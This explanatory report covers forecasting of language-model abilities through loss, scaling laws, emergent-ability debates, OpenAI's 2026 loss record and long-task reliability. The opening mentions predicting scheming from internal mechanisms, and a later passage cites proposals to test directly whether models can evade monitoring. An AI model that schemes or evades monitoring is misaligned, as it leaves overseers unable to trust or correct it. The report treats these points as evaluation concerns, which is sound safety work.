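A simpler predictor, the model's overall error during training, could rank runs by how soon they would gain the ability, but it gave no advance warning. A cruder version of the precursor also failed in all ten cases where the mechanism was useful for a different reason. The researchers don't claim that the method works for frontier models, and using it to predict scheming would require knowing which internal mechanism comes first.

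## Predicting abilities that current models do not yet have

Researchers could forecast when small models would gain an ability because they already knew which internal mechanism developed before it. When no model has an ability yet, nobody knows the mechanism and there are no successes to fit a curve to, so a forecaster has to start from a property that all models have, even weak ones.

The simplest such measurement is loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token in the text, an evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is the average of these logarithms with the sign reversed. Suppose a model gives 50%, 25%, 80% and 40% to four successive tokens. Its loss is 0.80, the same as if it had given each of them about 45%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, or 2.2 in this case, so the model is about as uncertain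 as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity.

### From computation to loss to a task score

To forecast a task score, an analyst first predicts a future model's loss from the computation its developer plans to use, and then predicts the score from the loss. The usual formula for the loss is a power law with a floor:

loss = a × C^(−b) + c

Here *C* is the computation used in training and *c* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never completely predictable. The analyst estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from smaller models. Suppose *c* is 0.6, a small model has a loss of 1.0, and each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and *c*. Three such increases lower the loss to 0.92, 0.86 and 0.80, with the improvements shrinking in a regular way.

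The relation between loss and score usually follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tests the whole chain from computation to loss to score on models of 36 sizes, using two broad collections of short tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Predictions for models trained with up to ten times as much computation as those used to fit the curve missed the overall scores by 6 percentage points on average. Individual tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but some predictions were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks.

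Epoch AI also found that the method needs some existing progress. If every model used for fitting scores close to zero, as is normal for an ability that no model has, the curve is nearly flat there and very different curves fit equally well. For example, two logistic curves can both give today's best model a score of 1% but give its successor 7% and 35%.

The relation between loss and score also depends on the training data. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design but different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text in their training data. With equal computation, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on BBH, a test of reasoning. Public models with the same loss also differed in their MMLU and BBH scores.

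One reason is that the average counts every token equally. Predicting the second half of a common phrase reduces the loss just as predicting the result of a calculation does, but only the calculation matters for a mathematics test. Ge and colleagues gave each token a weight and adjusted the weights until the weighted loss predicted benchmark scores as well as possible. With 550 example questions and more than 50 public models, they got mean squared errors of around 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. But they needed existing models' benchmark scores to find the weights. The method doesn't work for an ability that every model lacks, because all the scores would be zero.

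Loss predicts capability more reliably when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what researchers can learn about large models from small ones, cites work in which loss corresponded to capability across models that differed in size, design and even tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), as long as the training data were the same.

However, developers do change the data, and much of their progress comes from doing so. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the small scale they tested, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models by test scores, because loss on one fixed dataset is not a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

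### GPT-4's coding score and the dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known successful forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of the model's performance on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. OpenAI extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, assuming that the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem) would approach zero along a power law as computation increased.

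OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. It showed the results for one group, where its prediction was very accurate, and reported that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

But OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of these groups. The method needs an estimate of each small model's pass rate, so the small models must solve a problem at least occasionally. The forecast therefore covered problems that weaker models could already sometimes solve. Making many attempts can reveal such an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of failing all of its first 100, but should succeed about five times in 5,000. If a model never succeeds, the forecaster can't tell whether it is close to solving the problem or nowhere near.

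The same report includes a trend that reversed, so extending it would have given the wrong prediction. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Accuracy had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 got nearly every answer right.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for sudden improvements, in which larger models have an ability that smaller ones lack and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Their examples included arithmetic and multi-step reasoning questions.

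Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the tokens are independent, steady improvement on each token produces a score that stays near zero and then shoots up:

| Accuracy on each token | Whole answers correct |
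|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |

An evaluator who measured per-token accuracy would have foreseen the improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench appeared under only two scoring rules, exact match with the correct answer and multiple-choice grade.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. In a later study of five model families and twelve benchmarks, Schaeffer and colleagues traced each stage of the calculation that turns the probability a model assigns to the correct option into its final score. The relation with computation weakened at each stage, mainly because of the probability that models assigned to the specific wrong options.

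An invented question shows how this can happen:

| Option | Probability from the smaller model | Probability from the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong 1 | 8% | 25% |
| Wrong 2 | 5% | 4% |
| Wrong 3 | 2% | 1% |
| All other text | 75% | 50% |

The larger model gives the correct option twice as much probability, which lowers its loss. But it has also learned that the first wrong option is something people tend to say in this context, so it now picks that option and gets the question wrong. To predict the score, a forecaster would also have to predict how the probability of each wrong option changes, and these changes can be irregular. This probably explains why Epoch AI had particular trouble with multiple-choice tasks.

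These explanations make some sudden jumps predictable, but only if someone finds the smoother measurement first. The jumps can still be dangerous. An exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't work, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety, and it can rise from almost zero to a third within one or two model generations. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, choosing metrics carefully reduces the irregularity without eliminating it, and some scores get worse with scale or first fall and then rise, as in Hindsight Neglect.

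### Clean trends on a minority of tasks

A single success like the HumanEval forecast can't show how often such forecasts would work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing results to look for the simplest kind of predictable relation, in which a task score follows a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. They found a close fit on 18 of 46 tasks (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, followed a curve, jumped suddenly, didn't improve or got worse.

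This conflicts less with Epoch AI's results than it seems. A forecast can be within ten points even if the scores don't follow a straight line, and Epoch AI's most accurate forecasts were for averages over many tasks, where the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out. But averages are little help in predicting one particular ability. If new abilities behaved like these 46 tasks, a forecaster who expected a clean trend would be wrong more often than right, and could not tell in advance which abilities would follow one.

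Lourie and colleagues also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend. So a relation that holds in one developer's experiments may not hold in another's, even for the same task. All of these tasks are short, and there is no comparable count for agent tests.

### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of loss for models since GPT-3.5. The company measures loss on part of its own internal code that it keeps out of training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, connects several values to abilities. The third column below converts each loss into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token:

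| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model used on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not specified |

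Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from progress on loss, so loss should remain informative after today's benchmarks saturate. He thinks AI could bring rapid advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He also expects current methods of checking models' alignment to work less well at lower losses, and wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can monitor models better.

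But Pachocki doesn't claim to know which abilities will come next, and he writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The record therefore supports a forecast that something important will change, but not one as specific as models being able to guide a novice through a virology experiment. This difference matters a lot to someone who has to choose which safeguards to build.

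Even the general forecast is based on a few pairings of a loss with an ability, chosen after the ability had appeared. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but points out that it doesn't show that lower loss caused them, since everything about the models was improving at the same time. Scores on two benchmarks can be highly correlated over several years for the same reason.

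METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures to calculate how fast loss is falling. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 in five or six months, compared with about three years at the older rate. The paper doesn't convert loss into a forecast of any ability. But Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as calling perplexity a natural metric to track and to set limits on, which implies that she expects it to indicate something about what models can do.

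The older rate averages over a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. It barely moved over the next two years, and o3's loss was still 0.902. The ratio of seven therefore depends a good deal on treating a drop and a plateau as one slow decline. The line since February 2026 also covers less than a year.

A power law with a floor would normally make loss fall more slowly over time unless computation or efficiency grew faster, so the bend needs an explanation. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computation, and less to automation. The forum user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of delayed research at once. The timing fits, because the bend coincides with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described in similar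 terms. If gw is right, part of the recent rate is a one-time catch-up, and extending the line would predict the next set of abilities too early. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the rate could continue or increase. Loss figures from other developers over the same months could settle this, but OpenAI's alone can't.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend might also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. Changing the tokenizer, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, can also distort the measurement. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 270 tokens instead of 300, each token contains more to predict, so the loss per token rises from 0.90 to 1.00 even if the model predicts the text exactly as well as before. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the record would understate progress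 in 2024, but the tokenizer change couldn't explain a bend in 2026.

Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token would avoid the problem. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests doing this to compare companies' models. He has also reported a loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer, close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Comparing the two companies' finished models on hard tasks would help test how well loss predicts ability across developers.

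### What loss leaves out

Loss describes the base model, and much of what makes a good agent comes after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on the company's behalf in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

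The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from IT之家, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3's index score is 22 points higher. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of time horizon, o3 would be able to complete tasks roughly twenty times as long. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but is less capable than o1 or o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the two stronger models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal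 loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, since GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. A forecaster who relied on loss alone would have predicted almost no progress in that period and missed most of the improvement in agents. Pachocki accepts that reasoning in writing greatly increases what a model can do without reducing its loss.

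A falling loss is a reason to expect stronger models, but abilities may change even when loss is stable. Forecasting agents' abilities would also require predicting how much post-training will add, and no scaling law for that gain is yet as well tested as the one for loss. Kaplan's answer is to combine several measures, including benchmarks run after post-training and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

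Another difficulty, according to Pachocki, is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach. As models approach it, ever smaller reductions in loss should correspond to larger gains in ability. On long tasks, for example, a small improvement can make a large difference.

### Small gains on single steps and large gains on long tasks

If a model must get all *n* steps of a task right, and succeeds at each with probability *p* independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is *p* to the power *n*, as in the earlier example with 30 steps. Setting this to one half gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

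n = ln(0.5) / ln(p), or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p) when p is close to 1

| Success on each step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of the tasks a model can complete. Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 95% adds seven steps, while the much smaller increase from 99% to 99.9% adds more than 600.

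A nearly saturated test would barely register the improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy. On 500 questions, the first model makes about five mistakes and the second makes one at most. If 2% of the answer key is wrong, they score about 97.0% and 97.9%, which most readers would treat as a tie, even though the second model could handle tasks ten times as long. A plateau on a short test is therefore poor evidence that long-task abilities have stopped improving. The test also predicts those abilities least accurately in this range, because a small error in *p* becomes a large error in *n*.

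Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make this argument and then test how models perform when they carry out many simple steps. To measure execution alone, they supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. At each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The hundredth turn is no harder than the first, except that more turns have come before it.

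Most of the models got the first step right every time, but the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best open model in that experiment, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant success rate of 95.5% per turn would produce that drop, which a perfect score on the first step would not have predicted. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect at a single turn, so the saturated first-turn test did not show the difference in long execution.

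### Whether steps fail independently

In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the success rate fell as the turns went on, partly because the text the model had to keep track of grew longer. If a model's accuracy starts at 99.9% and declines evenly to 98% by the hundredth step, it will complete all 100 steps about 35% of the time. A prediction based on first-step accuracy alone would be 90%.

The researchers also found that mistakes led to more mistakes, an effect they call self-conditioning. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, and the models did worse on later turns when that share was higher. Using a larger model didn't fix this. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, and they could also do far more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 managed more than 1,000 and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

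Self-conditioning makes an agent that has made one mistake more likely to make another before fixing the first. This matters in most real work, where mistakes can be repaired. It doesn't change the chance of a run with no mistakes, because the effect starts only after the first one.

Agents that recover from their errors are more likely to finish long tasks. If an agent fails at 1% of its steps but notices and repairs four-fifths of those failures, only 0.2% of its steps cause the task to fail. Recovery therefore raises its chance of finishing 100 steps from 37% to 82%, without changing its accuracy on single steps. Results on the simulated banking tasks suggest that some models recover much better than others, so two models with equal quiz scores could differ greatly on long tasks.

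The formula is also inaccurate when success rates per step differ between tasks. Suppose a model's rate is 99.9% on half of its 100-step tasks and 95% on the other half. The average rate is 97.45%, from which the formula predicts that the model will complete 8% of the tasks. It would actually complete about 46%, because it succeeds at nearly all of the easier half. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks of similar length were split in a similar way.

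OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks allow a rough check. If steps failed independently at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the chance of success. The agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, which would imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the formula gives 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. Long tasks were much less difficult than the formula implies, as would be expected if agents can recover from errors and tasks differ in difficulty. Researchers may also have given the agents only the long tasks that looked manageable, which would exaggerate the gap.

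An agent's success rate also depends on how much work it may do before the evaluator stops it. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined agents that could use up to 50 million tokens on a task. Average success rose linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If each tenfold increase in the budget added ten percentage points, for example, an agent that succeeded 30% of the time with a million tokens would succeed 47% of the time with 50 million. A formula with a fixed number of steps and one attempt at each does not account for this effect.

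Although average success rose smoothly with budget, each task had its own fairly narrow range of budgets over which success went from unlikely to likely. This suggests that agents gradually accumulate progress, with setbacks, which Jorgensen and colleagues model as a random walk. If an agent were instead making repeated attempts with the same chance of success each time, the amount of work it needed would vary widely from run to run.

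When no model seems to have an ability, evaluators may have stopped their tests too early. A score of zero with a budget of one million tokens is weak evidence that the same model would fail with 50 million. Evaluators can partly check this by raising the budget on existing models, which is easier than forecasting what a future model will do.

Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models from 20 runs cut off at a million tokens, although the full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks with the 50-million-token budget. But they found it hard to predict which previously impossible tasks a new model would be able to do.
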